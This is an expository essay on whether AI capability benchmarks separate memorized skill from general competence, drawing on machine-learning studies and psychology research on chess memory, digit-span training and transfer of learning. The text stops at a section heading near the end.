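# Can capability evaluations tell narrow memorized skill apart from general competence?

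## What a benchmark score could reflect

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. Most evaluations score systems on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) credits benchmarks with much of the field's progress, because anyone can repeat them cheaply and every system faces the same questions. Their weakness is that different abilities can produce the same score. If two systems each answer 90% of a test correctly, one may still fail when the questions change.

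McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to decide whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and in the random starting values of the small component that gives the final answer. On the usual test, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On sentence pairs with subject and object swapped, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing gives 50%. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". A copy at 0% behaves as if a sentence implies any other sentence made of the same words, and the usual test did not distinguish these copies from the rest.

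Larger models show a milder version of this. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, compared models on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 multiple-choice questions from 14 disciplines. Even among models that scored above 60%, any two gave different answers to between 16% and 38% of the questions. Some disagreement is expected, since two models that each answer 70% of the questions correctly can miss different ones. Still, models with similar scores had different strengths.

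### Training data and test data

A language model is a program that learns to predict how a text continues. The text it learns from is its training data, which for the largest models includes much of the public internet. Most models then go through post-training, in which they learn from worked examples or from rewards for successful answers. The training distribution is the mix of material used in both stages, meaning what kinds of material occur and how often.

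*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) sorts chess positions by how familiar they probably are to a language model. Positions that occur at least 1,000 times in a database of master games are almost certainly inside the training distribution. Positions reached after each side makes ten random legal moves from the start are usually absent from the database but still look like chess, so they are near the distribution. Positions with pieces placed at random are outside it. The sorting involves some guesswork because companies seldom publish their training data.

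The standard practice in machine learning is to split one pool of data at random, train on one part and test on the other. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses a toy example to show what this can miss. A small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve the task: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons were smaller), or go by position. All three do well on test pictures from the same pool, so adding more of those pictures can't show which rule the network uses. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the shapes, the network's accuracy fell to chance because it had been using position.

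Any kind of test can separate two explanations of a score only if it includes questions on which the explanations predict different results.

### Four explanations

On MMLU, the older and easier relative of MMLU-Pro, the language model GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Guessing gives 25%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so the highest score a model could legitimately get is roughly 93%. There are four possible explanations for the improvement.

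The simplest possibility is *item recall*, in which the system answers a question correctly because that question, or a near copy, was in its training data. When training data contains test questions or answers, researchers call it contamination. Geirhos and colleagues describe the human equivalent, a student named Bob who memorizes a history chapter the night before an exam. When asked how many elephants Hannibal had, Bob does better than Alice, who has spent weeks trying to understand the period.

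A *pattern store* is a large collection of learned configurations and routines that works on familiar material in one domain but fails on other material. Chess masters' memory for positions from real games is the classic human example. Chollet describes a simple mechanical version, a program with a table of past situations and a good response to each. Given a new situation, the program finds the most similar one in the table and returns the response stored with it. It can answer questions it has never received, so it does more than item recall. With unlimited examples from any video game, it could play that game well, but those examples would never help it with anything else.

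*Rule mastery* means applying a domain's rules correctly in unfamiliar cases. For example, a general method for addition works on numbers that nobody has ever added before. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) points out that the method need not be the human one, as long as it works in general. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) found that models followed the rules of invented languages. It also searched the web for key phrases from its prompts and checked whether word-sequence statistics from eight large text collections would predict the right answers. It found only small matches, which makes recall a poor explanation. This result doesn't show how well the same models do outside language.

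*General competence* is ability that carries over to domains and tasks the system was not trained on. It includes the ability to learn new rules, and it always has limits. Chollet notes that people are very good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points but do worse than a simple algorithm at finding the longest.

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) raise a philosophical worry that applies to the whole list. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, they argue that a finite record of use never determines a unique rule. A thousand correct sums with numbers below 1,000 fit ordinary addition, but they also fit a rule that matches addition for those numbers and gives 5 whenever either number is 1,000 or more. No finite test can rule out every such alternative, but a test with larger numbers rules out this one, and in practice evaluators rule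 out alternatives one at a time.

The four explanations are matters of degree and can mix within one system. Millière and Rathkopf discuss small networks trained on clock-style arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around after a fixed maximum. During training, these networks formed a general method before their memorized answers stopped spoiling results on new problems. Models also generalize unevenly. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025), models trained on one task often did well on a range of new test sets, but each model underperformed on at least one, and no single test set made all of them underperform.

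With that caution, the pure cases make different predictions. Each row below describes a system that has nothing else to draw on.

| Source of the high score | Fresh questions of the same type | Unfamiliar cases or a changed rule | A game with undisclosed rules | An unrelated domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item recall | Large drop | Large drop | Failure | Near guessing |
| Pattern store | Little change | Large drop | Failure | Near guessing |
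| Rule mastery | Little change | Small drop at most | Little or no progress | Near guessing |
| General competence | Little change | Small drop at most | Progress after some exploration | Well above guessing |

The last column is weaker evidence than it looks. A system may have separate stores of patterns for law and chemistry, so Chollet argues that adding more known tasks to a benchmark does not change the kind of thing it measures. Practice can also undermine tests designed to be new. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer can have a model invent puzzles like those in the test, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the results, perhaps repeating this millions of times. The model still hasn't seen the private test puzzles, but it has now trained on similar ones. The foundation's newer games give the player neither the rules nor the goal.

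Here are scores for three imaginary systems. The published test has arithmetic problems. The changed rule is to write numbers in base nine, where the digits stop at 8, so 8 + 1 is written 10. The law questions have four options each, so guessing gives 25%.

| Invented scores | Published test | Fresh problems | Base nine | Undisclosed-rule games | Contract law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90% | 89% | 30% | 0% | 26% |
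| System B | 90% | 88% | 84% | 2% | 27% |
| System C | 90% | 75% | 72% | 60% | 70% |

System A's score did not fall on fresh problems, so it was not recalling the published answers. It appears to rely on stored patterns for ordinary arithmetic. System B has the rules of arithmetic but little else.

System C's 15-point drop on fresh problems suggests that it recalled some of the published answers. Suppose C recalls a share $r$ of them and solves 75% of the remaining problems without recall. Then $r + 0.75(1 - r) = 0.90$, which gives $r = 0.6$. On these assumptions C recalled 60% of the answers, and the drop is small only because C could have solved most of those problems anyway. Yet C is also the only one of the three systems that shows much sign of general competence. Contamination makes the published score unreliable as a measurement, but it isn't evidence that the system lacks the ability.

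### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

Chollet's 2019 paper separates skill, which is how well a system does a task, from intelligence, which he defines as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. System C looks like the most intelligent of the three, but judging that by Chollet's definition requires knowing how it acquired its skills.

In people, skill at a task usually goes with general competence. A strong chess player must have learned the game using abilities that also help with other tasks. A machine can have the skill without the general competence, because a developer can write the solution into the program or supply enormous amounts of practice. IBM took the first approach with Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997. OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2, is an example of the second. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players,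 but it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release ordinary players had found reliable ways to beat it.

Chollet turns the distinction into a formula. Schematically, each task contributes

$$\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

and the system's intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks, weighted by how much each task matters. Priors are the part of the solution that the system contains at the start. Experience is the relevant new information that it receives in training. Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that remains to be found by somebody who already has the starting system and the simplest program that handles the training cases. If that program also handles the test, the difficulty is zero and the task contributes nothing, however high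 the score.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because they depend on the length of the shortest program that can do a task, and no general procedure can find that length. Chollet concedes that fully accounting for prior knowledge is impractical. The formula is more useful as advice to test designers to choose tasks that the developers have not seen, limit practice, and state what knowledge the test assumes.

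A system's efficiency can also differ from its general competence. A system may pick up new games quickly because it was trained on thousands of others. Its score on Chollet's measure is lower the more that training bears on the new game, but someone who has to deal with the finished system will care mostly that it is quick.

### Competence and performance

System A may have the rules of arithmetic despite scoring 30% in base nine. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, what a person or system does on a particular occasion. Competence in this sense can be as narrow as the ability to add two-digit numbers. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a student who fails a mathematics problem when made to do it mentally but solves it at once with pen and paper, so a test that forbids paper would reveal little about the student's mathematical competence.

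A language model can fail a test because of the test conditions, even when it has the skill being tested. Many models solve problems when they can write out intermediate steps but fail the same problems when they must answer immediately. Unequal conditions can also distort comparisons with people. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which humans beat language models on sentences with deeply nested clauses. The humans had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the humans or better.

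A benchmark score can also depend on how the problems are worded. *The Wording Effect* (2026) reports that Phi-4, a Microsoft model, had an ordinary score of 93.4% on the school mathematics problems of the benchmark GSM8K. It solved 38.2% of the problems in every equivalent wording and 99.2% in at least one. Part of this spread is luck, because a model's answers can vary from run to run and more attempts mean more chances to fail or succeed. But luck does not explain all of it. In an experiment in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), two answers from the small model Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording stayed the same and 17.2% of the time when it changed. For Phi-4, the 99.2% is probably closer to what the model can achieve, and the 38.2% to what a user can rely on.

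This doesn't excuse every failure. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for speech, so researchers taught Nim sign language instead. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Because signing removed the suspected obstacle, this was much better evidence of a missing capacity than a failure to speak would have been. Evaluators can do the same for System A by letting it write out its steps, giving it an example or two in base nine, and testing it again.

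### What depends on the answer

AI developers use capability tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes safety frameworks in which companies name in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risks without safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training make biological weapons. The frameworks also explain how test results affect decisions to develop or release a model. Proposals for slowing development also rely on measurement. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a suggestion from OpenAI's chief scientist that companies agree on limits based partly on how well a model predicts text, and cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Kaplan notes that this measure does not depend on later reinforcement learning, so two models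 at the same limit could have learned different things from it.

If a benchmark score reflects memorized skill, treating it as a measure of general competence overstates what the system can do elsewhere. Suppose a company relies on a model to spot sabotage in code because it caught 90% of the tricks in a benchmark. If the model recognizes only tricks it has memorized, it will miss new ones.

A low score can also lead evaluators to underestimate a model, which is a worse mistake than overestimating it when the ability is dangerous. Scores depend heavily on the harness, the software around a model that controls what it sees, what it remembers and which tools it has. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* therefore makes separate forecasts for agents with basic set-ups and for agents with improved tools and prompts. A low score from a poor harness is at best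 a lower bound on the model's ability, and someone who later misuses the model may have a better harness.

Narrow memorized skill can still be dangerous. A model that has only memorized patterns from laboratory procedures could help a novice carry out a dangerous one almost as well as a model that understands them, as long as the work resembles what it memorized. General competence matters more for predicting how a system will handle a problem that nobody thought to test.

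## Memory experiments with human experts

A strong chess player can look at a position for a few seconds and then set up nearly all of it from memory. Either an exceptional memory or long familiarity with chess positions could explain this. Psychologists designed experiments to tell these explanations apart, and evaluators can use the same designs on AI systems.

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot did the best-known early work in the 1930s and 1940s. He showed players an unfamiliar position from a master game, took it away after 2 to 15 seconds, and asked them to rebuild it on another board. Gobet (1998), in *Expert Memory*, reports that de Groot's grandmaster put 93% of the pieces on the right squares, while the weakest player, a good amateur, placed barely half correctly. Players between these levels placed 72%, according to ChessBase, a publisher of chess software. The experiment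 was tiny, and *A Chess-Position Memory Test (from Adriaan de Groot)* (2009) mentions only four players, including de Groot himself and the former world champion Max Euwe.

De Groot also studied how players choose a move and found much less difference there. The masters did not consider more moves than the weaker players or look further ahead. They were better at picking out good moves to think about, while weaker players spent a lot of time on bad ones. Memory for positions was the clearest measurable sign of skill he found, even though remembering positions is not the goal of chess.

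### Real and random positions

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, added a control for general memory. They tested a master, a Class A player (a strong amateur) and a beginner. Each player saw a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it. Some positions came from published games, and others were real positions with the pieces moved to random squares. A player with a better general memory should do better on the random positions too.

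The table gives the average number of pieces each player placed correctly after a single view. The middle-game positions had 24 to 26 pieces and the endgames 12 to 15. The figures for random boards are approximate because Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, estimated them from a graph.

| Player | Real middle game | Real endgame | Random middle game |
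|---|---|---|---|
| Master | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| Class A player | 8 | 7 | 2.5 |
| Beginner | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The master's lead disappeared on the random boards, so a superior general memory can't explain it. A pattern store can.

Item recall was also possible, since the positions came from published games that a master might know. Chase and Simon could check this on a small scale in a follow-up with nine new positions. The master recognized four of the games, always within a second. Recognizing the game hardly helped, as he placed 83% of the pieces in those four positions and 79% in the other five.

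Sixteen pieces was a low score for a master, as de Groot's best players had replaced 23 or 24 out of 25. Some of Chase and Simon's original positions came from weaker players' games or from the middle of an exchange of pieces, and the master complained that he couldn't make sense of them. On the nine new positions, which were calmer, his score rose from 62% to 81%. The other two players also gained 15 points each, so he may have improved just because the new positions were easier for everyone, rather than because he needed familiar kinds of position.

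### Finding the chunks

Chase and Simon explained the master's recall with chunks, which are familiar groups of elements that an expert perceives and remembers as single units. People can hold only about seven unrelated items in short-term memory, but a master who holds five chunks of four or five pieces each remembers 20 to 25 pieces. This explanation needs an independent way to tell where one chunk ends and the next begins, because otherwise anyone could explain good recall by saying that the chunks must have been large.

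To determine where one chunk ended and the next began, Chase and Simon filmed the chess players copying a position that stayed in view. They assumed that a player takes in one chunk per glance. The gap between pieces placed after the same glance seldom exceeded two seconds, but it averaged about three seconds when the player looked back at the original before placing the next piece. The memory task had no glances to count, so Chase and Simon used the timing instead. They counted pieces placed within two seconds of each other as one chunk and took a longer pause to mark a new one.

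They then checked whether the boundary matched chess relations between the pieces. For each pair of successive pieces, they recorded whether one attacked or defended the other and whether the two stood on neighboring squares, had the same color, or were the same type. Pairs with a short pause between them shared many of these relations, while pairs with a long pause were much more like random pairs. Chase and Simon measured this similarity with a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no association. The relations across short pauses correlated 0.89 with those found within single glances in the copying task and −0.03 with those of random pairs. For long pauses, the correlation with random pairs was 0.87.

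The master's chunks were also patterns a chess player would recognize. Of the 77 he recalled across 14 positions, 60 were chains of pawns, castled kings with their defenders, or clusters of pieces of one color.

Chase and Simon expected players of all levels to recall about the same number of chunks, with the master's being larger. In middle games the master's first chunk was larger, averaging 3.8 pieces against the beginner's 2.4, but contrary to their prediction he also recalled more chunks, 7.7 against 5.3. Chase and Simon suggested that he might organize chunks into bigger structures, or that he might be filling in parts of the board from his knowledge of what such positions usually look like. The second possibility is a problem for any memory test that uses realistic material. De Groot estimated that a player could place more than 44% of the pieces correctly by setting up an average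 master position, without remembering anything about the one shown.

In the full chunking theory, short-term memory holds only a label for each chunk, and the label gives access to the chunk's contents in long-term memory. Chunks also bring moves to mind, which would explain how a master can find a good move without examining more possibilities than a weaker player.

### Chunks, locations and templates

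Writers on expertise often say that a chess master knows about 50,000 chunks, a figure that was estimated from a computer program rather than counted. *Expert Chess Memory* (Gobet and Simon, 1998) traces it to a 1973 program by Simon and Gilmartin that recalled chess positions by recognizing stored patterns. The program did better than a Class A player but worse than a master. Simon and Gilmartin extrapolated from its results that a master would need between 10,000 and 100,000 patterns, and later writers turned the range into a single figure.

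The psychologist Dennis Holding argued that as few as 2,500 chunks might be enough. A chunk might record only how pieces relate to each other, such as a pawn defending a bishop, and not which squares they stand on. It would then cover the same arrangement anywhere on the board and in either color. The dispute over the number of chunks therefore depended on how abstract the master's knowledge is.

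Gobet and Simon (1996) tested this with mirror images in *Recall of random and distorted chess positions*. They showed 25 players real positions for five seconds each. Some positions were unchanged, some had White's and Black's arrangements exchanged, some had left and right reversed, and some had both changes. Reversing left and right preserves every attack and defense but moves pieces to unusual squares. For example, a king that normally shelters on one side of the board now shelters on the other. If chunks recorded only relations, the reversal should not affect recall.

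Reversing left and right lowered recall. Masters recalled 77.3% of the pieces when left and right were normal and 62.9% when they were reversed. Recall fell from 49.7% to 38.6% for Experts, the level below master, and from 34.5% to 27.5% for Class A players. Exchanging the colors alone had no reliable effect.

Gobet and Simon also ran a computer simulation in which every chunk included the exact squares of its pieces. Reversing positions left to right lowered the simulation's recall by 11.4 percentage points on average and the human players' recall by 10.3. This close match is good evidence that many chunks include locations. It also removes Holding's main reason for proposing a much smaller number of chunks, though it doesn't confirm the estimate of 50,000.

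The simulation's only knowledge of chess was patterns on particular squares, yet it recalled about 53% of the pieces on reversed boards, compared with 65% on normal boards and at most 23% on random ones. Reversed boards still contain many familiar patterns. A system that stores only fixed patterns can therefore show just a modest drop on altered material.

Even so, a chunk that includes locations can lead to more general knowledge. Gobet and Simon point out that many different patterns on the board could prompt the same plan, such as an attack on the king. Their experiment shows how players recognize a position, but a recall test can't show how general the resulting ideas are.

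The chunking theory needed revision. The 1973 study had one player at each level, and the master was out of practice. Players could also pick up several pieces at once, so hand size might have limited the apparent size of a chunk. In their 1998 paper, Gobet and Simon repeated the work with 26 players, who had to select each piece separately on a computer display. The results supported the two-second boundary. After subtracting mouse-movement time, they found that 79.5% of the gaps within a glance were shorter than two seconds, compared with 1.1% of the gaps between glances. But masters' chunks were much larger than in 1973. In the mirror-image study, the largest chunk that masters recalled from a normal position averaged 11 pieces.

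In several experiments, researchers also gave players a distracting task between seeing a position and rebuilding it. If players were holding the chunks in short-term memory, the task should have cleared them out, but players rebuilt the positions almost as well as without it.

Gobet and Simon's template theory deals with both findings. They propose that patterns which recur often in a master's practice grow into templates. A template has a fixed core of about a dozen pieces, typical of a certain opening, and slots for details that vary. Learning a template may take hours, but a master who already has one can fill its slots in seconds, storing the details in long-term memory. A master who recognizes the opening knows most of the position at once and only has to note its particular details.

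Templates make a pattern store more flexible than the table of situations and responses that Chollet describes. An expert with templates can handle positions that differ in detail from any they have practiced.

### Random material still favors experts

Stronger chess players recall even random positions slightly better than weaker players do, although psychology textbooks took from Chase and Simon the rule that experts lose their advantage when the material is random. Gobet and Simon's 1996 review collected 13 experiments that showed random positions for ten seconds or less. The strongest group recalled more than the weakest in 12 of them, and the exception was Chase and Simon's own. An extra 400 points of Elo, the chess rating scale, went with about one more piece recalled on random boards and about five more on real ones. Most of the experiments had too few players to detect an effect as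 small as the one on random boards.

Experts in fields other than chess also remember scrambled material from their own field better than less experienced people do. *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) combined studies that used material such as shuffled lines of computer code or random notes on a musical staff. Experts did better in 49 of 55 experiments. The average correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41 across the 28 samples with enough data. Studies with weak results are less likely to be published, and correcting for this lowered the estimate to 0.29.

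Sala and Gobet attribute this effect to familiar chunks that still occur by chance in scrambled material. Someone who knows more chunks will spot more of them. This fits the computer simulation, which recalled more of the random boards as its store of patterns grew. It also fits the unusually high correlation in music, 0.69. Several of the music experiments used only five notes, each in one of nine positions, so shuffling could not make them very unfamiliar. Gobet and Waters, in *The Role of Constraints in Expert Memory*, randomized chess positions in several ways for 36 players and still found an effect of skill.

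Gobet and Simon don't think the leftover advantage reflects a slightly better memory in general. They cite a 1927 study in which top chess masters beat other people on memory tests with chess material but not on tests unrelated to chess.

Scrambling is therefore an imperfect control, because an expert who does slightly better than a novice on scrambled material may have no ability beyond a large store of patterns. The useful measurement is how much of the expert's advantage disappears when the material is scrambled, which in chess is about four-fifths.

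### An ordinary student who learned to recall 80 digits

Chess masters are already experts when researchers test them, so nobody knows what their memories were like before they learned the game. Chase and Ericsson (1980), in *Skilled Memory*, avoided this problem by training someone from the beginning. Their subject, SF, was an undergraduate with average memory and intelligence for a college student. An experimenter read him random digits, one per second, and he repeated them in order. The next list was one digit longer if he was right and one digit shorter if he was wrong. Over two years and more than 250 hours of practice, his digit span, the length of list he could typically repeat, rose from 7 to about 80.

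For the first four days SF repeated the digits to himself, as most people do. On day 4 he said he had reached his limit. On day 5 his span jumped, and he first mentioned using a memory aid. SF was a good long-distance runner, and he had started to turn groups of digits into running times. He remembered 3492, for example, as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. Later he added ages for groups that could not be times, so 896 became 89.6 years, a very old man.

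The code alone would have given him running times in no particular order. To keep them in sequence, he planned how to divide each list into groups of three or four digits and arrange the groups into larger sets. He could then recall each group by its place in the plan. Chase and Ericsson call this a retrieval structure.

The evidence so far is mostly SF's own account of his method, and people can be wrong about how they do things. Chase and Ericsson used his reports to predict which digits he could code, then tested the predictions. On day 42, before he had started using ages, they gave him lists designed to have no running times or easy patterns such as rising sequences. His span fell to 12.7, from an average of 15.9 over the previous four days. On day 47 they gave him lists made entirely of running times, and his span rose to 19.5 from an average of 15.3.

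Each test took only one session, but together they are convincing. A drop in performance alone could mean that the lists were harder for anyone, but a list full of running times should help only someone who uses running times.

SF also found ways around the block. The group 564 is not a time, because 5:64 has too many seconds, so he converted it to 6:04 and remembered that he had done so. Halfway through the session he also began dividing the lists differently. He split 13 digits into groups of 1, 3, 3, 3 and 3, instead of the 3, 3, 3 and 4 that Chase and Ericsson had expected, which gave him some running times they had not meant to leave in. He coded 41% of the groups as times, compared with 68% on the days before, and more than half of that 41% were conversions. On the first lists of the session, which grew longer until he made a mistake, he did almost as badly as when he had started the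 experiment, so the overall fall of 20% understates how much he depended on the code.

Other experiments interfered with SF's short-term memory. When he had to recite the alphabet for 20 seconds after hearing a list, he lost little except the last group of digits. Copying shapes for 20 seconds had no effect. By the end of a list, most of it was already in long-term memory. But his span dropped from 31.6 to 20.5 digits when he had to repeat a random letter aloud at the end of each group, just when he needed to hold the digits in mind and code them.

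Chase and Ericsson tested their subject with consonants after he had practiced with digits for three months. His consonant span was around 6. They found no transfer from the digit task, although the two tasks differ only in their symbols. His results show that a person can improve hugely on a standard memory test without getting better at remembering other things. Finding out how far training transfers in general takes controlled trials with groups.

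*Skilled Memory and Expertise* (Ericsson, 1988) describes three more people who, like SF, reached exceptional spans with practice. It also corrects part of the original explanation. Expert runners who coded a four-digit number as a running time could reliably recover only the first two digits, so the people with exceptional spans must have noticed other patterns as well. Blocking SF's code showed that he relied on running times, but not that they fully explained his span.

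### Using these designs in other tests

Similarly, someone evaluating an AI system could shuffle the lines of a program, choose problems where a suspected shortcut gives no answer, or write familiar problems in an invented notation.

Scrambling material can remove what makes a skill useful along with the familiar patterns. Chess players don't need to remember random arrangements of pieces, and a program with its lines shuffled usually doesn't run. An expert who does badly on such material was relying on its structure, but that could mean either recognizing familiar patterns or understanding the rules. To tell these apart, the altered material has to be unfamiliar but still obey the rules, like the positions that Pleiss and colleagues reached by random legal moves.

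Blocking a code requires a good guess about what it is. Chase and Ericsson studied SF's reports for about 40 sessions before they could write lists that he couldn't code. An evaluator who blocks the wrong shortcut will see no drop in the score and may conclude that there is no shortcut. A subject can also find a substitute, as SF did, so scores on early attempts may be more informative than an average over the whole test.

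Changing the symbols gave the clearest result with SF because his score could be compared with a baseline. Ordinary people can repeat about seven items, whether digits, letters or something else, so SF's span of 6 for consonants was normal. Without a baseline, a low score in a new notation might only mean that the notation is hard to use.

Stored patterns can also be part of real understanding, so finding them in an expert does not show that the expert lacks it. Chess masters use familiar patterns to win games. Gobet and Simon stress that players who imagine a move also recognize patterns in the resulting position, and these suggest further moves. They also describe an experiment in which players could ask questions about a position they had not seen. Novices asked where single pieces stood, while experts asked how the game had developed and what the plans were.

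In a 1982 experiment, Holding and Reynolds showed chess players partly random positions for a few seconds. Stronger players remembered these positions no better than weaker ones, but they searched more effectively when asked to find the best move. Holding took this as evidence that chess skill does not depend on recognizing patterns. Gobet and Simon reply that familiar patterns can reappear as a player looks ahead, so memory for the starting position is a poor test of whether skill depends on them. Under either interpretation, the stronger players had an ability that carried over to unfamiliar positions, and the memory test did not detect it.

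## Whether training one skill improves others in people

SF's span for digits grew with practice, but his span for consonants stayed at about six. Psychologists have also studied whether many other kinds of practice make people better at tasks they didn't train on. They call the improvement near transfer when the other task shares much with the trained one, and far transfer when it shares little. A pattern store should produce near transfer at most. Far transfer would mean that practice in one domain had built some general competence.

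### Common elements

Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, tested people on several tasks, trained them on one, and tested them again. In one experiment, people practiced marking every word that contained both e and s. In another, they estimated the areas of rectangles between 10 and 100 square centimeters and learned the right answer after each guess. Practice made them more accurate, but all except one person improved less on shapes unlike the training rectangles.

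Practice left accuracy uneven across sizes, even for the trained shapes. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimeters for an area of 41 and 3.1 for an area of 42. With ten guesses at each size, one gap like this could be luck, but in four of the six sets of results, luck could not plausibly explain all the gaps.

Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practicing one task improves another only where the two have elements in common. An element can be an idea or a habit. For example, someone estimating a triangle's area might compare it with a rectangle they remember as 49 square centimeters, or add a little to their guess because they have learned that they guess too low. This became known as the common-elements theory, and it predicts that transfer is common between similar tasks (near transfer) and rare between dissimilar ones (far transfer).

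Nobody has a list of the elements, so if practice helps with an apparently unrelated task, a defender of the theory can always say that the tasks must have shared some. To test the theory, researchers have to say in advance how similar two tasks are.

### Nine kinds of distance

In *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, Barnett and Ceci (2002) describe nine dimensions of transfer. Three concern what a person learned, and six concern the setting in which they use it. The table applies these dimensions to an imaginary student who learns in a biology lesson to test a fertilizer by giving it to only some plants.

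| Dimension | A small step from the lesson | A larger step |
|---|---|---|
| Learned skill | Repeating the procedure | Using the principle of a fair comparison |
| Change in performance | Doing the experiment faster | Designing better experiments |
| Memory demands | Using a comparison group when told to | Noticing that the problem needs one |
| Knowledge domain | Another plant experiment | A question about prices and sales |
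| Physical setting | The same classroom | At home |
| Time | The next day | A year later |
| Purpose | A school test | Finding out whether coffee spoils one's sleep |
| Social setting | Working alone, as in the lesson | Working in a group |
| Form | Another written exercise | A spoken discussion |

A test can be far from the training on one dimension and near it on all the others. A benchmark in a new subject, for example, may still use familiar four-option questions. Barnett and Ceci therefore think that estimating a single effect size for far transfer is a mistake. They found substantial evidence of transfer under some conditions, but many important conditions had never been tested.

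### Having a method and noticing that it applies

Memory demands can determine whether transfer happens. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave students a puzzle about a doctor treating a patient with a stomach tumor. A strong ray would destroy the tumor but also the healthy tissue in its path, while a weak ray would harm neither. One solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumor from different directions, so they are strong only where they meet.

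Some students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads will explode under a large force but not under a small group, so the general sends small groups down many roads at once. The story isn't about medicine, but its solution has the same structure as the medical problem's.

Most students could use the story when told that it might help. In an experiment with written booklets, 76% of those who had read it proposed at least part of the solution with several rays, compared with 8% of those who had read no story. A third group read a story with the same solution but a different problem, in which a general sends troops down many roads to put on a parade that the whole country can see. In that group, 49% succeeded. This suggests that similarity between the problems mattered, as well as similarity between the solutions.

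Gick and Holyoak then tested what happens without the hint. Students memorized the fortress story and two irrelevant ones in what looked like a separate memory experiment, and then tried the tumor problem. Eleven of the 12 students who were told that one of the stories might help solved it, compared with three of the 15 who received no hint. Two of those three gave only part of the solution and said they had not thought of using the stories. Both groups remembered the fortress story equally well, so forgetting can't explain the difference.

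In the last experiment, students memorized only the fortress story. Before the hint, 43% of them had solved the problem, and by the end 76% had.

The groups were small and there was only one puzzle, but the pattern has held up. In Pedone's (2001) summary of Gick and Holyoak's work, about 10% of people solved the puzzle with no story, about 30% with a story but no hint, and roughly another 50% after a hint. Bauernschmidt repeated the 1980 experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and also found that the hint helped.

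The hint narrowed the search to three stories without explaining the method, so students could have tried each story in turn. Outside a laboratory, almost anything a person remembers might be relevant.

When a system fails a problem given without a hint, an evaluator can't tell whether it lacks the method or didn't notice that the method applies. If it still fails with a hint, it either lacks the method or can't adapt it to the problem. If it succeeds only with the hint, it has the method but can't be relied on to use it.

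### Weeks of practice and general ability

Supporters of cognitive training hope that weeks or months of a demanding activity will improve general abilities such as reasoning. Many programs train working memory, the ability to hold information in mind briefly and work with it.

*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) is a second-order meta-analysis, which combines several meta-analyses that each average the results of many studies. It covers 332 samples with 21,968 people in total. Effects are given in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores vary. On an IQ test one standard deviation is 15 points, so an effect of 0.12 would be about two points.

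The analysis has three models. Model 1 covers near transfer, from working-memory training to other memory tasks. Model 2 covers far transfer, from the same training to tests of abilities such as reasoning and language. Model 3 adds far transfer from music lessons, chess lessons, video games and games that involve physical exercise. An active control group does another demanding activity instead of the training.

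| Model | Samples in all | Effect, all studies | Active control groups only | Active control groups, corrected for publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Memory training, near transfer | 99 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| 2. Memory training, far transfer | 119 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 3. All programs, far transfer | 233 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

Near transfer remained after both corrections, but Sala and colleagues doubt that the training improved working memory itself. People with better working memory usually reason better, so a real improvement should have raised reasoning scores too. They think participants probably just got better at a certain type of memory task, much as SF got better at coding digits.

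The last column of the table shows results corrected for publication bias, the shortage of published studies with weak results. A small study needs a large effect to reach statistical significance, so when small studies report larger effects than big ones, some small studies with weak results probably went unpublished. Sala and colleagues used this pattern to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. When the estimate gave no good evidence of an effect, they generally chose the available figure closest to zero. This choice favors their conclusion, but it makes little difference here because most of the effect in both far-transfer models had already disappeared when they looked only at studies with active control groups.

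They also checked whether some programs produced more far transfer than others, and found no more variation between programs than chance would produce. This partly answers Barnett and Ceci's objection to a single figure. But the analysis used only tests that people took right after training, so it can't show whether benefits appear later.

### Why the control group matters

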